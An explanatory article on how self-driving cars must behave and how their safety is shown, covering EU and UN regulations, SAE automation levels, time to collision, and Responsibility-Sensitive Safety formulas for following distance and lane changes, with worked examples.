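# Safe driving by autonomous vehicles: what the car must do and how its safety is shown

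## What a self-driving car must be able to do

A self-driving car does all the driving for part or all of a trip, without anyone in it having to watch the road. Such cars already carry paying passengers. In December, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that a fully driverless service had recently launched on the Las Vegas Strip and that robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents.

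Human drivers rely on a handbook, a test and years of habit. Engineers building a self-driving car must specify what that habit covers, such as how much room to leave, which gap in traffic is big enough, and what to do in fog. Someone must then show that the car behaves this way often enough. Regulators tend to judge the car against human drivers. New United Nations rules call for driving that matches or exceeds that of a competent human (UN News, 2026).

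### The system, the task and the conditions

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the terms on which the EU approves the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It defines an *automated driving system* as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task, on a sustained basis, under specified conditions. The *driving task* includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, recognising and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling the car's intentions with lights, horn and indicators. It excludes choosing the destination and the time of the trip, so a passenger who enters an address is not driving. Because the system must perform the entire task, one that does everything except watch for pedestrians does not qualify.

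The specified conditions, called the *operational design domain*, are the roads, areas, weather, light and times of day for which the manufacturer designed the system. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The manufacturer sets these limits. Draft UN rules, summarised in the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), would require the manufacturer to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other traffic it expects.

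A claim that a car is safe applies only within the car's domain. A spotless record on wide, dry suburban roads is almost no evidence that the car is safe in snow. Makers can legitimately make the problem easier by choosing a narrow domain. They also have a reason to define it tightly, since a loosely defined domain leaves them more to test, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade association, pointed out in comments to the US government. The car must then be able to recognize the limits of its domain.

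### Driving and helping to drive

Many cars on sale steer themselves but are not self-driving, because a person must still supervise them. Mercedes-Benz, for example, is bringing a system to the United States that works from one end of a trip to the other, starting with selected Californian cities in December 2026. Walford rightly lists it as driver assistance. Under the United Nations rules for this kind of product, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must monitor the road and the system permanently.

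The usual terms for the difference come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The current edition of its standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes six levels, roughly as follows.

| Level | What the feature does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Supervises continually, steps in when needed |
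| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises continually, steps in when needed |
| 3 | Drives, under defined conditions | Drives after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives, under defined conditions | Not needed to keep risk down |
| 5 | Drives, wherever and whenever a human could | Not needed |

Automated driving systems begin at Level 3. The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car may be at Level 2 on one street and Level 4 on the next. It depends on the role the designers gave the human, not on what the human actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is negligent, but is still the driver. The levels don't cover automatic emergency braking or lane-keeping assistance, because these intervene only for a moment before the person carries on driving.

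At Level 4, unlike the levels below it, the system must handle its own failures because no human is expected to take over. A higher level in the table does not mean a better system. SAE warns that its document is not a safety standard, and a Level 4 system can still be bad.

### Control and manoeuvre

The driving task has two layers. *Operational* functions control the car's position from moment to moment, for example by making small steering corrections within the lane or braking for a hazard. *Tactical* functions determine the car's maneuvers, including which lane to take, whether to overtake, and whether a gap is long enough to accept. The European Commission originally distinguished the two by timescale, with operational functions acting over milliseconds and tactical functions over seconds.

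The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced that wording when it amended several definitions to match the UN's. It now separates the layers by kind of task. For example, choosing a speed is tactical, and so is carrying out an overtaking manoeuvre once the car has decided on it. The timescales are still a good first guide to the layers, but they no longer have legal force.

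The term "real-time" also needs interpretation. In *Clarification of "real-time" as used in definitions of tactical and operational functions* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers, asked the UN to confirm that a system may combine live sensor readings with stored information such as maps, so that inspectors would have a clear answer when testing a car.

The layers fail in different ways, and one can fail while another works correctly. If a car joins a motorway by pulling into a gap that is too short, it may end up too close to a lorry even if its brakes respond perfectly, because the mistake was choosing that gap. A car that correctly decides to stay in its lane can still drift out of it if the steering is inaccurate.

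### Four kinds of situation

Annex II of the European Commission's 2022 regulation lists what the system must do, and its first four headings each cover a different driving situation.

In *normal traffic* the car must drive at safe speeds, keep suitable distances, obey the traffic rules and respond to anything that can be expected on or near a road, such as wheelchair users, lost cargo or a police officer directing traffic. It must also anticipate critical situations and slow down before they develop.

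In *critical traffic*, a self-driving car must detect the risk of a collision and brake or steer to avoid any reasonably foreseeable crash. If some risk to life is unavoidable, the car may not value people's lives differently based on their personal characteristics or prioritize the lives of people inside the car over those outside.

The car must detect when conditions are moving outside its *design domain*, the range of conditions it was built for. It must anticipate this where it can, and bring itself to a safe stop.

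Under *failures*, the car must diagnose its own faults and work out whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If so, it responds safely to the fault; otherwise, it stops.

A hypothetical trip shows how these fit together. A robotaxi is taking a passenger home across town on a November evening. Its maker designed it for streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not in thick fog. For ten minutes the car drives normally, following a bus, slowing a little for the wet road, signaling its turns, and slowing beside a row of parked vans because someone might walk out from between them.

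When a person gets in its way, the car brakes hard, avoids him, and returns to steady motion, which the regulation also requires. If fog reduces visibility towards the limit of its operational design domain, the car picks a safe place, stops, and alerts the remote operator. It may set off again only after the operator or the car's self-checks have confirmed that the reason for stopping has gone.

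Near the end of the trip, one of the car's cameras fails. The others cover the same view, and the car determines that it can continue. A minute later, part of the braking system also fails. The car can no longer perform the whole driving task, so it alerts the passenger, switches on the hazard lights and uses its remaining braking to stop, leaving the passenger to walk the last 300 metres.

The car never asks anyone to take the wheel. The regulation lets an operator, on board or remote, help in certain ways, such as by confirming a manoeuvre that the car proposes while stationary, but the operator "shall not drive". If the car cannot handle a situation any other way, it stops.

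The headings overlap more than the trip suggests. The regulation's definition of a critical scenario includes heavy rain, but rain can also mark the edge of the domain, and moderate rain is just a reason to slow down. Which heading a downpour falls under depends partly on what the manufacturer has declared. The UN's own guidance, in a November 2026 entry on the document tracker GlobalAutoRegs, lists only normal, critical and failure situations. The regulation it accompanies was still a draft then, and member countries had six months from a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July to object.

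### Where the danger comes from

The most familiar source of danger is a broken part, such as a failed sensor, a crashed computer or a leaking brake line. The European Commission uses the term *functional safety* for the absence of unreasonable risk from such malfunctions. Engineers have long experience with them, and much of the remedy is to have the car check itself for faults and carry backup equipment.

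A car can also misread the scene when all its parts are working. Low sun may wash out a camera image, or the software may mistake a person pushing a bicycle for something that will stay at the kerb. No fault warning appears, because nothing has broken. Fitting a second identical camera would not help much, because the same sun would blind it and the same software would make the same mistake.

The car must also allow for errors by other people that a reasonable person would foresee, such as a driver running a red light, a child chasing a ball, or a passenger opening a door at the wrong moment. The regulation groups these errors with the car's own misjudgments of a scene under *operational safety*, since both can cause harm without a fault in the system. Better perception addresses misjudgments such as misreading a bicycle, but to handle a driver who runs a red light, the car also needs some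 caution about what others might do next, which makes every trip longer.

### Measuring how close a collision is

Engineers most commonly judge whether a situation is becoming dangerous by the *time to collision*, which is the time left before two road users collide if neither changes speed or path. For one vehicle following another, the European Commission defines it as the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds.

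For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) might be 40 metres behind a lorry travelling at 12 metres per second.

Time to collision = 40 ÷ (20 − 12) = 5 seconds

If the car does nothing for two seconds, the gap shrinks to 24 metres and the time to collision to 3 seconds. When someone crosses the road ahead, the time to collision is the distance to that person's line of movement divided by the car's own speed. A car 25 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second has 2.5 seconds.

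Time to collision, the gap between two cars divided by the difference in their speeds, can miss the danger of following too closely. If two cars are 10 metres apart and both travelling at 30 metres per second, the speed difference is zero, so the formula gives no finite answer and the measure indicates no danger. But if the leading car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the follower does not react, they collide in about 1.8 seconds.

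Recorded driving partly supports this. The European Commission tested several such measures on data from SHRP2, an American study of everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to an October 2026 entry on GlobalAutoRegs. It scored how well each measure distinguished crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Time to collision scored 0.832, while plain distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883. Time to collision is useful, but a car that relied on it alone would follow other vehicles too closely.

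### Legal driving and collision-free driving

The regulation treats obeying the traffic rules and avoiding collisions as separate duties. A car usually meets both at once, because the rules exist largely to keep road users from hitting each other, but it can meet one without the other. For example, a car that enters a junction on green may hit a driver who ran the red light, even though it broke no rule. A car may also roll past a stop sign on an empty road at night, breaking the law without harming anyone.

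The difficult cases are those where requirements conflict and the car has to choose between them. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a two-way street and blocks the lane, and the centre line is solid, so traffic law forbids crossing it. If the car waits, it obeys the law and hits nothing, but it may hold up a queue for twenty minutes, and the European Commission also says it should avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. Most human drivers would look, edge out and pass the van. If the car does the same, it breaks the rule, unless the local code makes an exception for obstructions, and it enters a lane where vehicles may be coming the other way.

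The regulation gives first priority to protecting human life, which is enough to justify swerving over the line to miss a child. This priority does not settle the case of the van, where waiting loses only time. A sensible design would treat the two duties unequally: the car may cross the line only if the van is plainly not moving and it can see enough clear road to finish the pass, and it must never accept less clear road to save time. A remote operator could confirm the manoeuvre first, though that would not make it lawful. The regulation does imply that cars will sometimes cross lines on purpose, since the on-board recorder must store the start and end of any "intentional lane crossing" in the 30 seconds before a collision or emergency manoeuvre.

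Traffic law is difficult for a self-driving car to follow because it was written for people, and courts may have to decide what was reasonable. Drivers also follow local custom and negotiate with one another without words, as the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) notes. *Framing Rules of the Road Compliance for Driving Automation Systems* (2026) contrasts this tacit knowledge with a machine's need for legal requirements converted into explicit, objective logic.

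There is disagreement about how far the conversion can go. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation accepts obedience to traffic rules as a design goal but opposes making it a binding federal standard in the United States. It argues that the rules vary from place to place and often call for discretion, and that regulating separate software for every jurisdiction is impracticable. These objections have force when drafting a federal standard, but they are weaker when applied to an individual car, since a robotaxi that works in one city can surely be expected to know that city's rules. Chinese researchers have gone a good way towards writing such rules down. The testing method that China (2025) presented at the UN covers 12 core driving tasks with 398 evaluation criteria, though a long list of criteria does not by itself settle what a car should do about the van.

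Under the draft UN text quoted by Sidley, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". This is narrower than a duty to avoid every collision, since a car hit from behind while waiting at a red light has not caused one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation nevertheless considers the duty unachievable as written, given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physical limits on stopping. For collisions during a manufacturer's road tests before approval, SAE's *Clarification on crash causation* (2026) suggests that the manufacturer analyse the root cause and, if the system played a part, show what it has changed. If a test car pulled out around a van and hit a motorcycle, for example, the manufacturer would have to explain why the system had classified the lane as clear, and fix the problem.

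## Following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance

A self-driving car cannot use time to collision to decide how closely to follow, because two cars driving ten metres apart at the same speed have no finite time to collision. The best-known method for setting the gap is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving proposed in 2017 by Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Its following rule requires a gap large enough for the car behind to stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes hard at any moment.

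The rule on following distance is one of five in Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019). A car must not hit the vehicle in front or cut in recklessly. It may take its right of way only if other drivers give it, so it must yield to a driver who wrongly goes first. It must be cautious where its view is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. These rules run in a separate layer from the software that plans the driving. The planner may depend on machine learning that nobody can fully check, but the RSS layer restricts the car to manoeuvres that satisfy the formulas.

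### Deriving the distance

A following distance is safe if the rear car can stop without hitting the front car under the following conditions. The front car brakes to a halt as hard as anyone can reasonably expect. The rear car is accelerating when this braking starts and keeps accelerating until its system responds. It then brakes only as hard as its designers can guarantee.

The calculation uses six quantities. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and the response time is ρ (rho). The rear car's greatest acceleration during that time is a. Its minimum guaranteed braking is b_min, and the front car's hardest braking is b_max.

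During the response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ at its original speed, plus ½·a·ρ² because it is accelerating. Its speed is now v_r + a·ρ. A car that brakes steadily needs a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, so the rear car travels a further (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) before it stops. The front car, by the same reasoning, travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops, and that much road becomes available to the car behind. The gap has to supply the rest:

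d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the front car is so much faster that the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, so it could cover 15.4 metres and reach 31.5 metres per second before it brakes. The front car can stop in 56.3 metres. If the rear car is certain to brake at 4 m/s² or more, it needs up to another 124 metres to stop, and the minimum gap is about 83 metres, or 2.8 seconds of driving. If it is certain to brake at 6 m/s² or more, it needs up to 82.7 metres, and the gap falls to about 42 metres, or 1.4 seconds.

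The gap halves between these two results because the designers have committed to harder braking by their own car, with the road and traffic unchanged. The other assumptions also affect the gap. Starting from the 42-metre gap, a response time of one second would raise it to 66 metres, and a front car able to brake at 12 m/s² would raise it to 61 metres. If the rear car never accelerated while responding, 34 metres would be enough.

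The choice also affects how much traffic a road can carry. If every car is five metres long and travels at 108 km/h, one lane carries about 2,300 cars an hour with the 42-metre gap and about 1,200 with the 83-metre gap.

### The two-second rule and the UN's time gaps

Learner drivers use a much simpler rule, which is to stay two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, or two to three in some versions. They can check the gap by counting from the moment that vehicle passes a lamp post. In Germany, according to Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open software library that implements RSS, drivers commonly halve their speed in km/h and leave that many metres, a gap of 1.8 seconds.

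United Nations Regulation No. 157 has a rule of the same type for automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h with a driver available to take over. The text from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees international vehicle rules, sets a minimum gap for cars that rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h and is never less than two metres. Larger buses and lorries must leave 1.2 to 2.4 seconds over the same speed range. Above 60 km/h, the system must follow the rules of the country it is in.

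| Rule | Gap at 60 km/h | Gap at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, guaranteed braking 4 m/s² | 33 m | 83 m |
| RSS, guaranteed braking 6 m/s² | 19 m | 42 m |
| Two seconds | 33 m | 60 m |
| Half the speed in km/h | 30 m | 54 m |
| Regulation No. 157, cars | 26.7 m | National rule |

With weaker guaranteed braking, the two-second rule agrees with RSS almost exactly at 60 km/h but gives much too short a gap on the motorway, because the distance covered in two seconds grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. The rule also ignores the speed of the vehicle ahead. A car doing 108 km/h would leave 60 metres even behind a lorry doing 72 km/h, but RSS with braking of 6 m/s² requires 73 metres because the slower lorry can stop in a shorter distance.

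The UN's table gives minimum distances. The same regulation also requires the system to avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. A car that needs more than the table's 26.7 metres to do this at 60 km/h must therefore leave a larger gap. With the other values from the example above, 26.7 metres is enough for a car that guarantees braking of about 4.7 m/s².

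These gaps come from the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) lists a later supplement, mostly about lane changes, as adopted. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists a sixth supplement as under consideration.

### When the gap becomes too short

A safe gap can become too short when the vehicle ahead slows down or another vehicle moves in front of the car. Under RSS, the situation is dangerous only if the sideways distance is also too small, so a car alongside in the next lane does not trigger braking.

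Once the situation is dangerous, the rear car has the response time, ρ, to react, and must not accelerate harder than a during that time. Mobileye's rule then requires it to brake at b_min or harder until it has restored a safe distance or come to a complete stop. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. If the cars collide, whichever driver or system broke these limits is responsible, and both may share responsibility.

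If another driver cuts into the gap, that driver, rather than the car behind, is at fault under RSS, but the car behind must still brake. The model has a separate minimum braking rate for this case, so designers can choose a gentler one than usual.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the RSS model, acknowledges that the responses it requires can be quite harsh, reducing comfort and using more fuel. A more serious concern is that a human driver following too closely may run into a robotaxi that brakes sharply to restore its gap. Under RSS, that driver would be responsible, but this does not protect the robotaxi's passengers from injury. *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* (Qi, 2024) concludes that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety when automated cars share the road with human drivers, and proposes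 a driving strategy that tolerates human errors.

Much of this danger is avoidable, because a car can usually restore a safe distance without braking hard. Suppose a driver cuts in 15 metres ahead of a car, and both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second. The safe distance at that speed is 42 metres. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² once it has responded, it regains a safe distance in about 0.8 seconds, having slowed to about 25 metres per second. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it takes about 2.1 seconds. Both times are short because the safe distance shrinks quickly as the car becomes slower than the one ahead.

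The gentler response adds 1.3 seconds during which the car might be unable to stop in time if the intruder braked at full force. That risk is probably acceptable on a busy road, where a tailgating driver behind is much more likely than an emergency stop by someone who has just changed lanes. It would not be acceptable if the intruder's brake lights were already on. Regulation No. 157 makes roughly this distinction by requiring the system to readjust its gap at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless the situation calls for an emergency manoeuvre. The system must also try to avoid *string instability*, in which each following vehicle brakes harder than the one in front until traffic further back comes to a halt.

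Mobileye has also proposed using RSS in ordinary cars. Its system, called automatic preventive braking, would brake lightly as soon as the gap became unsafe, whereas automatic emergency braking waits until a collision is imminent and then brakes as hard as it can. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes the system, which is meant to prevent most crashes without reducing the amount of traffic a road can carry. Early braking also helps the driver behind, who sees the brake lights sooner and has less speed to lose.

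### How people follow, and what a longer gap costs

Human drivers often leave less room than they need. Althoff and Lösch studied this in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, using video recordings of American traffic from June 2005 that covered 2,442 vehicles on a boulevard and 6,101 on a highway. Every tenth of a second, they compared the gap in front of each vehicle with the safe distance, which is the gap it would need if the vehicle ahead braked fully. They allowed human drivers two seconds to react, and left out gaps more than five times the safe distance.

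By this measure, the gap was too short in 52% of observations on the boulevard and 61% on the highway. The researchers then imagined an automated car in each driver's place, moving the same way but reacting in 0.3 seconds. With that reaction time, the gap was too short in only 3% of observations on the boulevard and 1% on the highway. Changing the reaction time to 0.2 or 0.4 seconds made little difference.

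Unlike RSS, Althoff and Lösch's calculation assumes that every vehicle brakes equally well, at 8 m/s², reasoning that tyres differ little on the same dry road. At equal speeds the two braking distances then cancel, and the safe gap is speed multiplied by reaction time. At 30 metres per second that is 9 metres for the automated car and 60 for the human driver. RSS requires 42 or 83 metres in the earlier examples, mainly because it allows for the car ahead having better brakes. The shorter gap therefore doesn't show that a self-driving car using RSS can follow as closely as people do. Most of the disagreement about whether safe cars would fit into traffic comes from differing assumptions about how well the car ahead can brake.

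In the same recordings, drivers often cut into very little space, so leaving a short gap evidently does not keep them out. On the highway, 29% of merges were into gaps that were already too short for the human driver behind. The recordings also bear on the common objection that a car leaving a large gap will be less safe because people will constantly cut into it. Just after a merge, the new gap was too short for a human driver 79% of the time, but too short for the automated car only 14% of the time, because the automated car reacts more quickly.

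These drivers were leaving human-sized gaps, though, so the recordings don't show how many more cars would cut into a gap of 83 metres, but some surely would. Each cut-in causes only a small delay, because the car has to drop back by roughly one gap and one car length. With a 42-metre gap at 30 metres per second, that adds about 1.6 seconds, so twenty cut-ins would make a trip about half a minute longer. The risk is in the seconds before the car has dropped back, and more cut-ins mean more time spent too close to the vehicle ahead.

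Simulations of RSS show both a benefit and a drawback. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used 6,146 episodes of freeway following recorded during everyday driving in Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. It replaced the human drivers with simulated cars that used two standard methods of controlling speed, with RSS added to each. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe.

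They also tried to make the formula less conservative. The original assumes that the car may accelerate at its maximum rate throughout the response time. The modified version used the car's acceleration from a moment earlier, if the car was speeding up, and added a small gap for when the cars are standing still. Average speeds rose and the gaps became shorter. In most of the near-crashes, the smallest time to collision rose on average from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one control method, and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other. The change disturbed the cars' acceleration, and the researchers had to adapt both controllers.

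Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result with simulated adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. They changed RSS so that the distance at which it intervened depended on what the car intended to do. When the vehicle ahead suddenly slowed, the modified RSS was about as safe as the original in most of the risky scenarios, and the car followed more efficiently.

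Intel's engineers considered dropping the allowance for acceleration that the car has no plan to make, which seems wasteful, but they kept it. Without it, the RSS software would need information about every acceleration, including unintended ones such as those from rolling downhill. And if regulators adopted the formula as law, the distance would apply whether or not the car planned to accelerate. The downhill problem looks solvable, since a car can measure its own acceleration and the slope. A fault that opens the throttle is harder to rule out, so a designer who drops the allowance to shorten the gap should first show that such a fault is very rare.

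A car that follows at less than the RSS distance is not necessarily close to crashing. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous situations for testing self-driving software, notes that the response time and cautious braking values can overstate the distance a car needs to avoid a collision, so it instead uses distances based on the physical limits of braking. That makes sense for finding tests that are difficult but survivable. A car on the road needs the larger margin because it can't predict which situation it will face.

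### Unknown brakes and changing grip

RSS's safety guarantee holds only if its inputs are correct, and the car cannot measure some of them. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined this problem in detail in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study funded by Intel. A car cannot detect whether the one ahead has upgraded brakes or unusually good tyres. It cannot determine its own braking ability exactly either, because brakes weaken when hot or wet from puddles, and tyres wear down. Grip can differ even between two cars on the same stretch of road, for example if the first brakes on cleared tarmac and the second is slightly to one side, on ice.

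A car designed for the worst case in every respect would leave gaps too long for people to accept in good weather. Koopman and colleagues calculated the RSS distance at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) for different ranges of braking, measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). The gap was about 40 metres when the rear car was guaranteed to brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car could brake at up to 1 g. It was 695 metres when the rear car was on ice and was guaranteed to brake at only 0.05 g.

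They also found a gap in the formula. It compares only where the two cars stop, which is sufficient if the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. If the rear car brakes harder, the two can collide while both are still moving. In an example from Althoff and Lösch, a car travelling at 30 m/s is 20 metres behind one travelling at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 3 m/s², and the rear car reacts after one second and brakes at 10 m/s². By the formula, the rear car stops almost 12 metres behind the front one, but it would actually hit the front car after about 1.8 seconds. Koopman and colleagues therefore add a condition that the rear car must stay behind at every moment, not just when both have stopped.

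One proposal for handling unknown road grip is to divide the operational design domain into many small parts, such as flat dry motorway or a hill with possible ice. Each part has its own braking limits and safe distance. The car works out which part it is in and changes its gap to match. It could widen the gap before reaching a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has not detected ice.

This makes the following distance practical, but the guarantee holds only if the car has chosen the right part of the domain. A car that mistakes black ice for wet tarmac will keep the correct distance for wet tarmac, which is too short for ice. Still, engineers can test how well the car recognises an icy road, and the car can slow down when it is unsure, an option that a single worst-case figure for every road would not offer.

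### Choosing the values

Intel suggests values for the safe-distance calculation and describes them as a conservative starting point, open for discussion. They are a response time of one second for the automated car and two for everyone else, a possible acceleration of 3.5 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s². Intel took the braking figures from a rule of thumb in German driving schools, and notes that some modern cars can brake at 12 m/s². At 50 km/h, its values give a gap of 41 metres, compared with 25 metres under the German half-speed convention and 20.8 metres under Regulation No. 157.

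For heavy vehicles, existing law gives a firmer basis for guaranteed braking. A proposal to extend Regulation No. 157 to lorries, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), used 5 m/s², the minimum deceleration that UN rules already require lorry brakes to achieve, though a badly maintained lorry may fall short of it.

The main industry standard on the subject is IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2022. It lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a designer must consider in a set of traffic scenarios, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. The standard is not tied to RSS, and designers must find suitable values for these assumptions themselves. IEEE (2026) reports that it added a guide to applying the standard, IEEE 3321, in April 2025 and an amendment covering more scenarios and kinds of road user in May 2026. The guide includes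 methods for finding values and checking them against a chosen safety target.

The IEEE standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE warns that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A company could comply fully and still have a car that misjudges the distance to a lorry. All eight voting members of the working group are companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, while regulators such as the US Department of Transportation attend only as occasional observers. The companies know the engineering best, but they also gain from shorter gaps, which is a reason for regulators to be more involved in choosing the values.

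One way to find values is to measure what drivers do. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) used recorded traffic to set limits for four of the standard's scenarios, so that road users exceed each limit at a known rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) calibrated RSS on 200 cut-ins in Shanghai in which the time to collision fell below three seconds. Huang, Elli and colleagues, in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, proposed another method based on everyday driving.

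Recorded driving behaviour is a poor guide to how much room to leave, though it gives a good estimate of how often the car ahead will brake hard. More than half of the drivers in the American recordings followed too closely by the researchers' own measure, so a model fitted to match them would classify such distances as safe.

*SafeCast* (2025) forecasts the movements of surrounding traffic. It estimates braking and acceleration limits from the vehicles' recent paths and uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways. Estimating limits from recent paths suits forecasting, which aims to predict what people will probably do, but it would be a risky way to set b_max, because a driver who has braked gently for the past minute can still brake hard.

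Grip is a better value to adjust while driving, because it physically limits what the car can do. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a model to assess the road surface from camera images, then sets the car's assumed braking to the lower of its brake limit and its grip limit. In the example at 108 km/h, a wet road that limited the car's braking to 4.9 m/s² would lengthen the gap from 42 to 60 metres, if the car in front could still brake at 8 m/s². The method also adds a margin for poor visibility, which grows with speed and is zero when visibility is perfect.

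Response time can vary as well. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car, so any connection delay counts towards the response time. At 108 km/h with guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², each extra tenth of a second lengthens the safe gap by almost five metres. A car whose connection slows down therefore has to drop back even if nothing has changed on the road ahead.

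## Changing lanes and overtaking

To overtake a slow lorry, a car has to give up the safe distance it has been keeping and move into a gap between other vehicles, whose drivers may not expect it. On a two-way road, it also has to drive towards oncoming traffic for several seconds.

### The steps of a lane change

When a self-driving car catches up with a lorry on a motorway, it first decides whether passing is worthwhile. If its exit is only a kilometre away, staying behind the lorry delays it by a few seconds, while passing would mean moving back almost at once. The European Commission requires a car to prepare for its exit by driving in the lane next to the exit lane, without slowing unnecessarily before it moves into the exit lane.

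The car must then signal as the local traffic rules require and switch its indicator off after the lane change. A computer can check the timing. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) suggests two tests for a car leaving a motorway. The first checks that the indicator was on continuously for a period such as five seconds before the car crossed into the exit lane, which catches late signals. The second checks that the car entered the exit lane within a set time of signalling, which catches early signals.

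Before changing lanes, the car checks that the new lane has enough room behind the vehicle ahead and in front of the vehicle behind. On a three-lane road, it must also watch for a vehicle in the far lane heading for the same space.

If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car moves sideways at 1 metre per second, changing lanes takes 3.5 seconds. A vehicle closing from behind at 10 metres per second comes 35 metres nearer in that time, so the car must keep checking the gap as it moves. If the gap closes early in the lane change, the car returns to its old lane, provided no other vehicle has filled the space it left.

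The Commission requires the car to record every lane change it abandons. The car must keep a record of a lane change's start and end only if an abandoned lane change, an emergency manoeuvre or a collision follows within 30 seconds. A manufacturer can therefore count how often its cars abandon lane changes, and a high count is an early sign that they are choosing gaps badly.

### Room to the side

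RSS, the model behind the following distance, also sets a minimum sideways distance between cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, assume that two cars accelerate sideways towards each other during the response time, ρ. Both then brake sideways, in practice by steering straight again, until neither is moving sideways. The initial distance is safe if at least a small margin, μ, remains between them.

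If a car is moving towards the other at sideways speed u, its greatest sideways acceleration is a, and its minimum sideways braking is b, it uses up this much room:

s = u·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (u + a·ρ)²/(2·b)

The minimum sideways distance is μ plus the room that each car uses:

d = μ + s₁ + s₂

If the cars are moving apart fast enough to make s₁ + s₂ negative, the minimum is simply μ.

For example, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, two cars that are both keeping to their lanes need about 0.26 metres between them. If one is moving towards the other at 1 metre per second, they need 1.5 metres. If both are moving towards the same middle lane at that speed, they need 2.8 metres, so each has to notice the other's move almost as soon as it starts.

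Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if the sideways and lengthwise distances are both too short, because two vehicles can collide only if they overlap in both directions. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no lengthwise gap, and cars in the same lane have no sideways gap. If lacking a gap in one direction were enough to count as dangerous, no car could follow or pass another.

How the cars must respond depends on which distance was still safe just before the danger began. If a car drifts towards one beside it, the sideways distance was the last to become unsafe, so both must stop moving towards each other. Neither has to slow down unless the drifting car ends up in front. The other must then brake as it would for any cut-in.

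### Testing the gap behind

A vehicle far behind in the new lane can still be a danger if it is much faster. Suppose it is faster by Δv (delta v), and its driver responds after ρ seconds, then brakes at a constant rate β (beta) until the two speeds match.

During the response time the vehicle gains Δv·ρ. While braking, it gains another Δv²/(2β). The gap must therefore be at least:

Δv·ρ + Δv²/(2β)

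Dividing by Δv turns this gap into a time to collision:

time to collision ≥ Δv/(2β) + ρ

When a self-driving car turns into a lane where other traffic has priority, the European Commission allows 1.5 seconds for an approaching driver to respond, then braking of no more than 3 m/s² on a dry road. The Commission takes its limits for ordinary lane changes from UN Regulation No. 157, but the turning values also illustrate how the test works on a motorway. At a speed difference of 5 metres per second, the car needs 2.3 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. If the speed difference quadruples to 20 metres per second, the car needs 4.8 seconds, or 97 metres, about eight times the gap.

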